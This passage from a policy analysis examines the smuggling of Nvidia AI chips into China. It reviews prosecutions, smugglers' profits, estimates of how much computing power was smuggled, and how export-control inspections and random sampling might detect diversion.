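| Janford Realtor | 400 chips delivered, later shipments stopped | A100, H100, H200 | September 2023 to November 2025 | Charges against four people in November 2025 |
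| Greg Lui | More than $300 million | H100 in the one order described | Shipments in 2023 and 2024 | Arrest and charges in 2026 |
| Taiwan | 130 servers ordered, 74 delivered | B300 | February 2025 to 2026 | Indictment of nine people in August 2026; one suspect at large |

The Department of Justice alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the direction of the Super Micro defendants, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often give $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted servers, which goes further than the allegation. The total diverted could be much higher than $510 million, since that figure covers only a few weeks. Those were the last weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date, which the defendants may have been hurrying to beat.

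Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November, which may be when a later version was signed or filed. His plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not prove what the other defendants did. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. The third defendant, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, has not been arrested. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the men broke its rules.

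In Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation based in Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million came from China by wire transfer.

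The charges against two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, are allegations. Yuan ran an IT services company in Virginia and Gong owned a technology company in New York, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). In *Criminal Complaint* (2025), BIS special agent Fox alleges that the wider conspiracy began by November 2023 and that Yuan joined it in May 2025. That month, agents detained a shipment of chips in New Jersey. The people waiting for it thought an undercover agent had stolen it, and one of them allegedly offered $1 million to get it back.

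Investigators seized more than $50 million in chips in the operation, according to Axios' *DOJ: 2 men detained over scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China* (2025). If all of those chips were part of Hsu's $160 million, he and his partners lost a little under a third of their goods, close to the break-even point for a premium of 1.5. Smugglers as a whole must lose a smaller share, since rings that lose nothing rarely end up in court.

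The Janford case is much smaller. Prosecutors say Janford Realtor, a Florida company, acted as the buyer for chips bound for China. Despite its name, it had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege in a November 2025 indictment that 400 A100s reached China and that investigators stopped later shipments of H100s and H200s.

Greg Lui owned Earthmade Computer, a private California company. Prosecutors allege that he and others shipped servers through Malaysia and Singapore to buyers in China, according to a syndicated report on NDTV Profit. In one order, he allegedly bought 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If all his servers had cost that much, $300 million would have paid for nearly 1,070.

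### A worked example from Taiwan

The Taiwanese indictment allows a rough calculation of a smuggling ring's profit and loss. Prosecutors allege that Flying Tiger Technology, a server reseller, falsely claimed that 130 B300 servers would stay in Taiwan. The group got 74 to China, and the authorities seized the other 56, or 43%. According to Focus Taiwan, prosecutors say the company's head, who is still at large, received more than $21.2 million in illicit proceeds.

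That comes to about $286,000 for each server delivered. This is presumably profit, since it cannot be the full sale price of servers that cost around twice as much legally. If it was the group's whole profit and the servers had cost $550,000 each, the 56 seized servers would have cost $30.8 million, leaving a loss of nearly $10 million. If the group had sold the same 74 servers for $3 million each, it would have made about $150 million after paying for the seized ones.

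The group may not have lost money. The Chinese buyers may have paid in advance for the seized servers, and the $21.2 million may exclude money that other participants received. The Next Web (2026) puts the price of a B300 server in China at around $1 million, which would leave a margin of about $450,000. The remaining $164,000 per server could have covered transport, brokers and payments to insiders, or the group may have sold before prices rose that high.

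After the Super Micro arrests, Nvidia called diverting its servers "a losing proposition across the board", citing its refusal to support smuggled machines and the strength of enforcement, according to AP. That may have been true for the Taiwanese group, which lost 43% of the servers, at the prices it got, but it would have been false at November 2026 prices.

The personal risk was also lower in Taiwan than in the United States. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged eight of the nine defendants with breach of trust and forgery, and the ninth over money taken from a distributor. They are seeking the maximum of five years for four of them, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Taiwan charges nine people for smuggling high-end AI servers to China*, a copy of an AP story. Even if a five-year sentence were certain, someone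 who received $21.2 million and could keep it would make more than $4 million for each year in prison.

### Large-scale smuggling began when premiums were low

All four American schemes allegedly began in 2023, three of them between September and November. That October, BIS banned the A800 and H800, which Chinese firms had been buying legally. The timing suggests that losing the legal supply mattered more than any jump in the value of the banned chips.

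The premium was small for much of the period that followed, and was still only about 1.5 for a B200 server in July 2025. Yet the Super Micro defendants' intermediary allegedly ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers during this period. By the time the premium reached 5 in late 2026, dealers were running out of stock.

When smugglers had reliable access to servers and little risk of detection, a modest markup on thousands of machines was evidently enough to sustain large-scale smuggling. The high premium of 2026 probably owed more to the loss of those conditions and to growing demand than to smugglers wanting more profit. A higher premium should still attract more smuggling if nothing else changes, but the cases suggest that access to servers limits the trade more than a shortage of willing smugglers does.

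### Insiders and legitimate businesses

In 2023, CNAS thought that most chip smugglers were independent entrepreneurs. Defendants since then have included the co-founder of a listed company, the head of an IT firm with a Chinese parent, and a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office. Small traders still operate, but the largest alleged schemes relied on people who could place or approve big orders without arousing suspicion.

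Insiders became more valuable to smugglers as manufacturers checked their customers more carefully. Super Micro's compliance staff held shipments and began audits as the intermediary's orders grew, but prosecutors allege that Liaw and his colleague in Taiwan got the holds lifted and undermined the audits (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). In the Taiwanese case, the Nvidia manager allegedly reported that a required inspection was complete while concealing that the data centre could not have run the servers.

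Manufacturers may also be slow to question a good customer. The alleged front company accounted for 5% of what Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). A salesperson who lost that account would have had trouble replacing it.

Prosecutions have mostly not reached the final buyers. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that US officials suspect Alibaba was one of several end customers for servers diverted through a company in Bangkok. If they are right, some large Chinese firms have been less cautious about smuggled chips than they appeared, though a buyer may not know how a supplier obtained its servers. American prosecutors can rarely arrest people in China, so their cases mainly affect suppliers outside the country.

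### How long the schemes ran

The Super Micro scheme had allegedly run for about 29 months when prosecutors announced charges. The Janford scheme had run for about 26 months. In Gatekeeper, agents intervened after about 18 months and announced charges after 25. Authorities arrested Lui more than a year after his last alleged shipments.

Prosecutors indicted the Taiwanese group 13 months after it made its plan in July 2025, and the first detentions came in May 2026. This speed may not mean that investigators are getting faster, because a scheme that began in 2025 can appear in the list only if they discovered it quickly. Schemes that will run for two or three years before anyone notices are still missing, so recent cases would look short even if detection had not improved.

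For the same reason, we cannot tell from the cases whether the typical smuggling operation has grown. The largest began in 2023 and the newest is one of the smaller ones by value, but a scheme as large as the 2023 one might have begun in 2025 and still be undiscovered. Better hardware makes each shipment more valuable. Lui's H100 servers cost about $281,000 each, roughly half as much as a B300 server, so a smuggler today can move the same value in about half as many machines.

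### Do prosecutions deter?

There is little evidence that news of arrests deterred established smugglers. The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. Ten days later, according to the Super Micro indictment, Sun and others were preparing to deceive a Commerce Department inspector about servers that had already gone to China. They may have had little choice by then, because admitting the truth would have exposed them. The case suggests that people already deep in a scheme have strong reasons to continue it.

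Prosecutions seem to have done more by closing supply routes. Reuters' sources linked the shortage of B300s in early 2026 to the Super Micro arrests, which closed what may have been the largest single smuggling channel. Other governments then began scrutinizing the same companies. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, Singapore said in November that it was investigating Super Micro and complained of limited cooperation, which the company disputes. Nvidia cut the number of Asian firms approved to buy its AI chips. Even if no smugglers were deterred, honest suppliers would have had good reason to turn away more of the customers they had doubts about.

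Fewer servers then sold for much more money, as Becker, Murphy and Grossman's model predicts when buyers are reluctant to cut back. If the aim is to limit China's computing power, prosecutions that raise prices by reducing supply are a success, whatever the remaining smugglers earn. But those smugglers then have more money to spend on finding another way in. Whether they succeed depends on how easily they can replace a channel like the one through Super Micro, and nine months of rising prices suggest that they had not fully done so by November.

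Over time, prosecutions will probably remove careless small traders and leave more of the business to organisations with real companies, good connections and people inside the supply chain. These are harder to tell apart from legitimate customers. But moving billions of dollars' worth of servers involves many people who can testify against one another, and the threat of a long American prison sentence gives each of them a reason to talk first. Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities and could receive a shorter sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. Sun's plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it, and an employee of Yuan's company also gave investigators information.

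## How much computing power is smuggled and what newer chips add to it

Court cases cover only discovered shipments. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated the scale of the whole trade by counting chips that had left the legitimate supply chain and, separately, chips that dealers sold inside China. Its central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025. That was about as much computing power as the American AI company xAI had at the time, and roughly a third of China's total and 3% of the world's.

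The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, so the true figure could be less than half or more than twice the central estimate. Much of the uncertainty comes from a single assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI also gives separate figures for 2024 and 2025, which help test whether each smuggled chip provides more computing power than earlier ones did.

### Counting diverted chips

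Epoch AI collected allegations of diversion in 2024 and 2025 from indictments and news investigations. It left out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 29,000 | about 28,000 |
| Epoch AI's total (entries are rounded) | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

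Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power, and both are uncertain. For Super Micro, Epoch AI started from the full $2.5 billion of servers that the alleged front company ordered, although the only specific figure prosecutors give for servers reaching China is $510 million. For Megaspeed, it used the difference between two counts. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but the gap alone doesn't show where they are, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

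Epoch AI adjusts for these doubts and then for undetected smuggling. Using the middle of each range it assumes, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The allegations add up to 282,000 H100e.
2. Between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, as did between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the midpoints leaves about 191,000.
3. Reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate, which leaves about 153,000.
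4. Only about 25% of smuggled computing power has come to light, so the total is four times as large, or about 612,000.

Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number and records the range of results. The median for this side of the estimate was about 530,000 H100e, a little below the figure from the shortcut.

### How the detection rate drives the range

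The fourth step matters most. Keeping everything else at its middle value and changing only the detection rate gives very different totals:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total through 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 H100e |
| 25% | 612,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 191,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the diversion estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. Varying the detection rate from 10% to 80% covers almost all of that interval. The report's main text gives 10% to 80% as the range for the rate, but a note gives 10% to 60%. Using 60% as the upper limit would raise the bottom of the table's range by about a third.

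The central value of 25% is based partly on detection rates for other crimes. Epoch AI cites rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, which it considers better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial deception. It also points out that detection is easier than interception, because customs officers have to catch a shipment in transit, while investigators who catch a repeat offender can learn about years of earlier deals.

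The detection rate is probably lower for recent shipments, because the known American schemes allegedly ran for about two years or more before prosecutors announced charges. But investigators may find large schemes more easily than small ones. If so, they could have detected a large share of the smuggled chips while missing most of the smugglers.

A fixed detection rate also makes the estimate sensitive to individual discoveries. If the Super Micro case had stayed secret and Epoch AI had still assumed a 25% detection rate, the shortcut would have given about 274,000 H100e instead of 612,000, even though the same number of chips would have reached China.

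### Counting what dealers sell

Epoch AI made its resale estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. It took most of its inputs from Grunewald and Fist, who had estimated smuggling in 2024 for CNAS.

Grunewald and Fist started from the *Wall Street Journal*'s count of about 70 distributors. That count could be too high, because some might have had no real stock or run several online shops each, or too low, because others might not have advertised, so Grunewald and Fist assumed there were between 38 and 150. They assumed each distributor sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

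The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips per dealer, which gives about 118,000 chips a year. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers and that buyers arrange to import the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 144,000. It then blends this estimate with the diversion count to reach a final figure of 169,000 chips for 2024.

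The weakest part of the estimate is the number of chips each dealer sells. News reports collected by Grunewald and Fist suggested an average of about 200 a year, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 dealers would sell about 15,000 chips a year. They allowed for much more because journalists had also reported single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Most of the estimate therefore depends on how many dealers handle orders that large, and journalists are more likely to hear about a large order than a typical one.

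Epoch AI widened its estimate for 2025 to between 20 and 200 dealers because fewer journalists had counted them. It also allowed for larger sellers, such as Gate of the Era, during the H20 ban.

The *Financial Times*' investigation of that period provides a partial check. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion in sales the newspaper found into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Its own estimate for the whole of 2025 averages 70,000 chips a quarter. If Epoch AI is right, the newspaper found only about a third of the sales, and probably less, because the ban should have made those months busier than average. That is plausible for an investigation based on particular deals, but it means the largest published investigation does not corroborate about two-thirds of the estimated trade.

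### Combining the two counts

The resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the simulated results of the two methods, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The average has a narrower range than either estimate. Its median of 660,000 is closer to the higher of the two medians than the weights would suggest, because both distributions have a long tail of large values that pulls the average up.

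Averaging the two counts justifies a narrower range only if their errors differ. But five of the smaller cases appear in both counts, and some of the Super Micro servers in the diversion count may be the same machines the *Financial Times* found on sale. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

The 660,000 figure also includes chips that have broken down since they arrived or that their owners have never managed to run.

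### Three estimates with much the same evidence

Epoch AI's figure is higher than the two other main public estimates, but well within their ranges.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

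The second row comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the newsletter's analyst Aqib Zakaria. Epoch AI dates it to April 2025, but it must be from 2026 because it uses the Super Micro case.

The three estimates agree partly because they build on one another. For 2024, Zakaria reused Grunewald and Fist's estimate of 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100e. Grunewald and Fist had assumed that about a third of the chips were weaker A100s, so Epoch AI calculates that they came to only about 103,000 H100e. For 2025, Zakaria ran a simulation similar to Grunewald and Fist's, which gave 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI used Grunewald and Fist's dealer numbers and sales volumes for its resale estimate and thanks all three researchers for comments on its report.

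The Super Micro charges also affected more than one estimate. They raised Zakaria's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 H100e, and they account for half of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases. The agreement between the estimates is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

Epoch AI's diversion count is the most independent evidence because it starts from cases outside China rather than dealers inside it. It supports an estimate of hundreds of thousands of smuggled H100-equivalents, but only if its assumed detection rate is roughly right.

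It also suggests that Grunewald and Fist estimated the size of the trade roughly correctly but may have underestimated one of the routes. They gave only a 20% chance that smugglers had made major use of cloud companies as fronts in 2024, in addition to small shell companies. They thought such a front might order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40% to 99% of them. The two largest entries on Epoch AI's list, Super Micro's customer and Megaspeed, both involve companies buying on that scale. Both cases remain allegations, and many of the chips involved date from 2025.

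Nvidia describes the trade as much smaller. In October 2026, it said that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). The quote doesn't specify what the percentage is a share of. If it is a share of the world's AI computing power, which Zakaria puts at 20 million H100e, the diversion would be less than 100,000 H100e. That would be compatible with Epoch AI's estimate if the court cases cover only a fraction of the smuggling.

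### A share of what?

Zakaria's figures also show how much the importance of smuggling depends on what else is counted.

| Source of China's computing power | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
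| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Smuggled chips make up 16% of this total, or 25% excluding rented chips. Using Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled chips instead of 452,000 raises these shares to about 22% and 33%. Epoch AI's "third of China's total compute" covers only chips physically in China, so it overstates how much Chinese firms depended on smuggling before the November 2026 rule restricted renting.

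A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, estimated the total from the computing power needed to train and run China's AI models, and got almost the same figure of 2.8 million H100e. The authors compared notes only after finishing, so his result gives the total some independent support, but it doesn't show how much of that computing power was smuggled. If the smuggled amount were 300,000 H100e higher, for example, Chinese firms could be renting 300,000 less, and the total would be the same.

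The H100e also measures raw arithmetic, which makes smuggled chips look more important for running finished models than they are. Zakaria says the legally imported H20, despite its weak arithmetic, is arguably better than an H100 at answering users' questions. Grunewald and Fist accounted for this by estimating how much of each chip's speed developers can use in practice. Their median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, but only 6% of the capacity for running models.

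### What trade and procurement records add

In September 2026, C4ADS published evidence from documents rather than from dealers or prosecutors. Besides the 56 chips that universities and research institutes had bought, it identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip H100 server. If all the chips were H100s at that price, there would be around 400 of them, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's central estimate.

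The university purchases were also small. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes, for example, a contract for four A100s, which together provide about 1.3 H100e, and a tender, not yet awarded, for two A800s and ten gaming cards.

C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume because it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents. That method misses chips that smugglers declare as something else. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes an air shipment from Malaysia that Shanghai Kezhan received in May 2025. Customs documents listed the goods as "storage chassis", but each unit cost $264,108, far too much for a chassis and a normal price for a server with H100 or H200 chips. The shipment was worth $11 million, almost as much as the 50 shipments C4ADS found combined.

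Procurement records are better evidence of who uses banned chips than of how many there are. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records and traced a network of 374 companies and institutions. The network includes army units and universities as well as sellers, so this count cannot replace estimates of the number of dealers. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not cut off the military.

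C4ADS's work isn't entirely independent of the earlier estimates either, because both Epoch AI and Grunewald and Fist rely on the August 2024 *New York Times* investigation, for which C4ADS (2024) searched more than 100,000 procurement documents. Its September 2026 findings confirm that restricted chips reach China by several routes, but they do little to show whether the total is closer to 290,000 or 1.6 million H100e.

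### Computing power per smuggled chip

Epoch AI's figures for each year support the premise that newer chips add computing power to the trade.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 169,000 | 280,000 | 1.7 times |
| Computing power (H100e) | 159,000 | 480,000 | 3.0 times |
| H100e per chip | 0.94 | 1.71 | 1.8 times |

Better hardware contributed slightly more than the increase in the number of chips to the growth in smuggled computing power between 2024 and 2025. The 2025 mix of models alone would have added about 131,000 H100e, and the increase in the number of chips alone would have added about 104,000. The remaining 86,000 came from the two changes together, since the additional chips were also better.

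The 82% increase in computing power per chip was faster than the long-run trend of about 62% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. The difference is probably due to timing, because Blackwell chips were only just reaching the market at the end of 2024 and smugglers switched to them during 2025.

These ratios depend on assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumed that about 83% of the 2024 chips were H100s and H200s, and that Blackwell chips made up about half of the 2025 total. If Blackwells had made up only a quarter of the 2025 total, the average would have been roughly 1.4 H100e per chip instead of 1.7. But there is fairly good evidence that the Blackwell share was large. The *Financial Times* found that the B200 was the most sought-after and widely available smuggled chip, and the Super Micro indictment describes B200 shipments from April 2025.

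The other two estimates imply a similar improvement. Grunewald and Fist's figures for 2024 work out to about 0.76 H100e per chip, and ChinaTalk's for 2025 to about 1.44, or 1.9 times as much. Growth in the number of chips is less certain because Epoch AI's intervals for the two years overlap heavily (66,000 to 440,000 chips for 2024 and 110,000 to 751,000 for 2025).

The average computing power per smuggled chip could not keep rising at the same rate for long without another generation of chips. Even if every chip smuggled in 2026 were a Blackwell, the average would be at most about 2.5 H100e, 46% more than in 2025. Shortages in 2026 may have kept the average lower because buyers went back to A100s and modified gaming cards.

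### Fewer servers for the same computing power

Newer chips reduce the number that must be smuggled into China to supply a given amount of computing power. ChinaTalk counts an A100 as about 0.315 H100 equivalents (H100e) and a B200 as about 2.5, so 100,000 H100e would take about 317,000 A100s or 40,000 B200s.

| Chip | H100e per eight-chip server | Servers needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
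| A100 | 2.52 | about 39,700 |
| H100 | 8 | 12,500 |
| B200 | 20 | 5,000 |

ChinaTalk's ratio for the B200 is slightly high. The B200 has 2.3 times the TPP of the H100, and at that ratio the task would take about 5,400 servers. With either ratio, it would take less than half as many servers as with H100s and about an eighth to a seventh as many as with A100s.

The cost has fallen too. The H100 servers in the Greg Lui case cost about $281,000 each, so 12,500 of them would cost $3.5 billion. In mid-2025, a B200 server cost about $280,000 to $330,000 outside China, so 5,000 would cost $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion. A smuggler could therefore buy the same computing power for less than half the money, with fewer shipments for officials to notice.

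A smuggler would need about as many B300 servers as B200 servers to reach 100,000 H100e, because the B300 is no faster in dense 8-bit arithmetic. But measured by TPP, which counts the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, about 3,700 B300 servers would match 100,000 H100s.

Better chips let a smuggler move more computing power in each server, but they don't by themselves give China a larger share of the world's total, because chips sold legally in other countries have been improving too.

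### Can smugglers move the newest systems?

Nvidia's most powerful Blackwell systems are racks of 72 chips rather than eight-chip servers. A GB300 rack stands two metres tall, can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms and needs liquid cooling. The owner of a smuggled one would need a building with suitable pipes and power, and people who can repair the rack without Nvidia's help. If smugglers cannot supply such systems, black-market buyers will miss some of the gains from newer hardware.

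According to Fortune, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Bloomberg in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and said that a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence of any AI chip’* (2025) reports that he also called such systems "fairly easy to keep track of". According to Quartz, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told lawmakers the same year that diversion was happening and called it "a fact".

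Large-scale smugglers use commercial freight and false paperwork, and sellers have described labelling servers as tea or toys. Weight would be a serious obstacle to someone carrying chips through an airport, but a rack weighing a tonne and a half is an ordinary load for a lorry or cargo plane. At ChinaTalk's figure of 2.5 H100e per chip, supplying 100,000 H100e would take about 560 racks, or a little over 800 tonnes of freight.

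The GB300 rack that a Shanghai firm pledged as loan collateral appears to have reached China. According to The Straits Times, Bloomberg entered its serial number into a public warranty database, and the number matched a rack made by the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. A second company's filing described a GB200 server, which also contains Blackwell chips, at the same data centre. Neither filing proves that the hardware was running, but a lender would have had little reason to accept the rack as security if it thought the rack was useless.

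Bloomberg could not find out how the rack reached China, and Gigabyte would not say who first bought it. A large system may be easy to track, but only if someone keeps checking where it is.

Cooling and servicing are probably bigger obstacles than weight. A data centre designed for air-cooled servers needs new equipment before it can run these racks. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how much smuggled hardware is usable in large clusters, because Nvidia will not service it and nobody knows how well other engineers can. These problems should matter least to large operators that can build data centres for the racks and employ their own specialists. The Shanghai site, for instance, is part of a project designed for as many as 800,000 servers. Its planned computing power per unit of electricity would be extremely hard to achieve with Chinese chips, though the smuggled hardware in the filings is only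 a small fraction of what the project would need.

### Eight-chip servers are still on sale

Manufacturers also put the B200 and B300 in eight-chip servers, so smugglers can sell Blackwell chips without moving full racks. Dealers in Shenzhen advertise these servers, and the Taiwanese group allegedly sent them to China. The 74 B300 servers that got through in that case had about as much computing power as 168 H100 servers.

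Data from exposed computers support this. The Vanguard USA reported that the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips through unprotected monitoring software at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. Of these, 374 were Blackwell chips, and about 86% of the Blackwells were in groups of eight. In *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*, Liu linked 32 of the Blackwells, all B300s, to the network of state-owned China Telecom.

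Lava warned that a machine with a Chinese internet address may be elsewhere, since its traffic may only pass through China. Its sample also covers only owners who left their monitoring software open, so it can't be used to count the Blackwells in China. Still, the sample is consistent with buyers there mostly using eight-chip servers.

Other signs of Blackwell use in China are weaker. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of the chips in Chinese AI models. But a developer who legally rented chips in Malaysia could leave the same traces.

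The fast direct links in smaller servers join only eight chips, compared with 72 in a rack. The H100e count therefore overstates what smaller servers can do relative to a rack when training a large model or running one too big for eight chips. This matters less to start-ups that run smaller models, and such firms make up much of the known demand.

Smuggling would become harder if Nvidia sold a future generation of chips only as full racks. Buyers could no longer start with one server, and smugglers would lose 72 chips in each seizure instead of eight. But companies that ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time from one dealer could still do so, since that is only about three or four racks.

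Smugglers might also move components rather than complete systems. Grunewald and Fist found Chinese retailers advertising Chinese-made servers containing banned Nvidia chips, which suggests that the chips had entered the country as cards or modules. Rebuilding a liquid-cooled rack would be harder than fitting a board into a server. It would take skilled engineers and matching parts, which a large organisation can find more easily than a small trader.

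## How far enforcement and chip tracking can keep up

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has asked Congress to give BIS $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year. That is about what 150 smuggled B300 servers would cost at the prices Shenzhen dealers were asking in November 2026. The money would have to pay for the bureau's work on all controlled goods, not only chips.

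The trade that BIS has to watch is far larger. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72% from a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a *Financial Times* story. Some of that revenue came from Taiwan and China, and some presumably came from networking equipment. But at $43,000 per chip, the bulk price in the Indonesian sale, the full amount would buy about 2.4 million chips. The budget request is less than 0.5% of that revenue.

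The fourth premise of the argument against chip controls is that enforcement grows more slowly than the profits and computing power at stake. In money terms, this is almost certainly true, since the gross margin on a smuggled B300 server rose about 27-fold in a year and no government budget grows that fast. But enforcement can work without matching smugglers' spending. As of July 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, yet black-market prices that year suggest that smuggled servers were becoming harder to get.

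### What an inspection can establish

An end-use check is a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and that the buyer is using them as declared. For AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the owner first send the export licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the delivery records. Inspectors would then compare a random sample of chips with the list, check that the machines work and photograph what they find.

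A visit like this depends on accurate records. BIS knows how many chips exporters have reported sending to a customer, but most data centres don't have to keep a log of what they hold now. Without a log, an inspector can notice that a building is much too small for the chips supposedly inside it, but may not notice if a smaller number are missing.

With a reliable list, a small random sample can reveal a large loss. If a share *m* of the chips is missing and an inspector asks to see *n* chips at random, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is

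1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

| Share of chips missing | Chips to request for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 37% | 7 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

An inspector needs about as many readings for a fleet of a million chips as for one of 10,000, as long as the sample is random and each reading is trustworthy.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could check chips without sending an inspector, by picking serial numbers at random and giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Removing a few chips should not disrupt data centres much, since they already replace faulty ones. One American supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. The embassies would need secure storage and staff trained to recognise fakes, so Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few high-risk countries, such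 as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

A missing chip may be in a warehouse or at another lawful site, so its absence does not prove smuggling. In September 2024, US officials visited a data centre in Malaysia run by Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, and found some of the chips still in their boxes. They suspected the chips might be going to China but had no firm evidence, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, which relays the *New York Times*.

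Owners can also deceive inspectors, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check the identity of their guides as well as the machines. Inspections also work better when they are unannounced. The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting known nuclear facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It now combines inspections with many other kinds of information about a country, and BIS would need to do something similar to find chips at undeclared sites.

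### Megaspeed: a slow investigation of a large buyer

The Megaspeed case shows how long enforcement can take even when officials are suspicious. The company began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business and became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. It denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

The dates below come mainly from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

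| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation |
| September 2024 | US officials visit the Malaysian site |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | Speedmatrix imports $4.6 billion of hardware |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | US agents and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed; Nvidia stops selling to it |
| 16 November 2026 | The two departments publish their statement |
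| 23 November 2026 | Commerce blacklists Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other firms |

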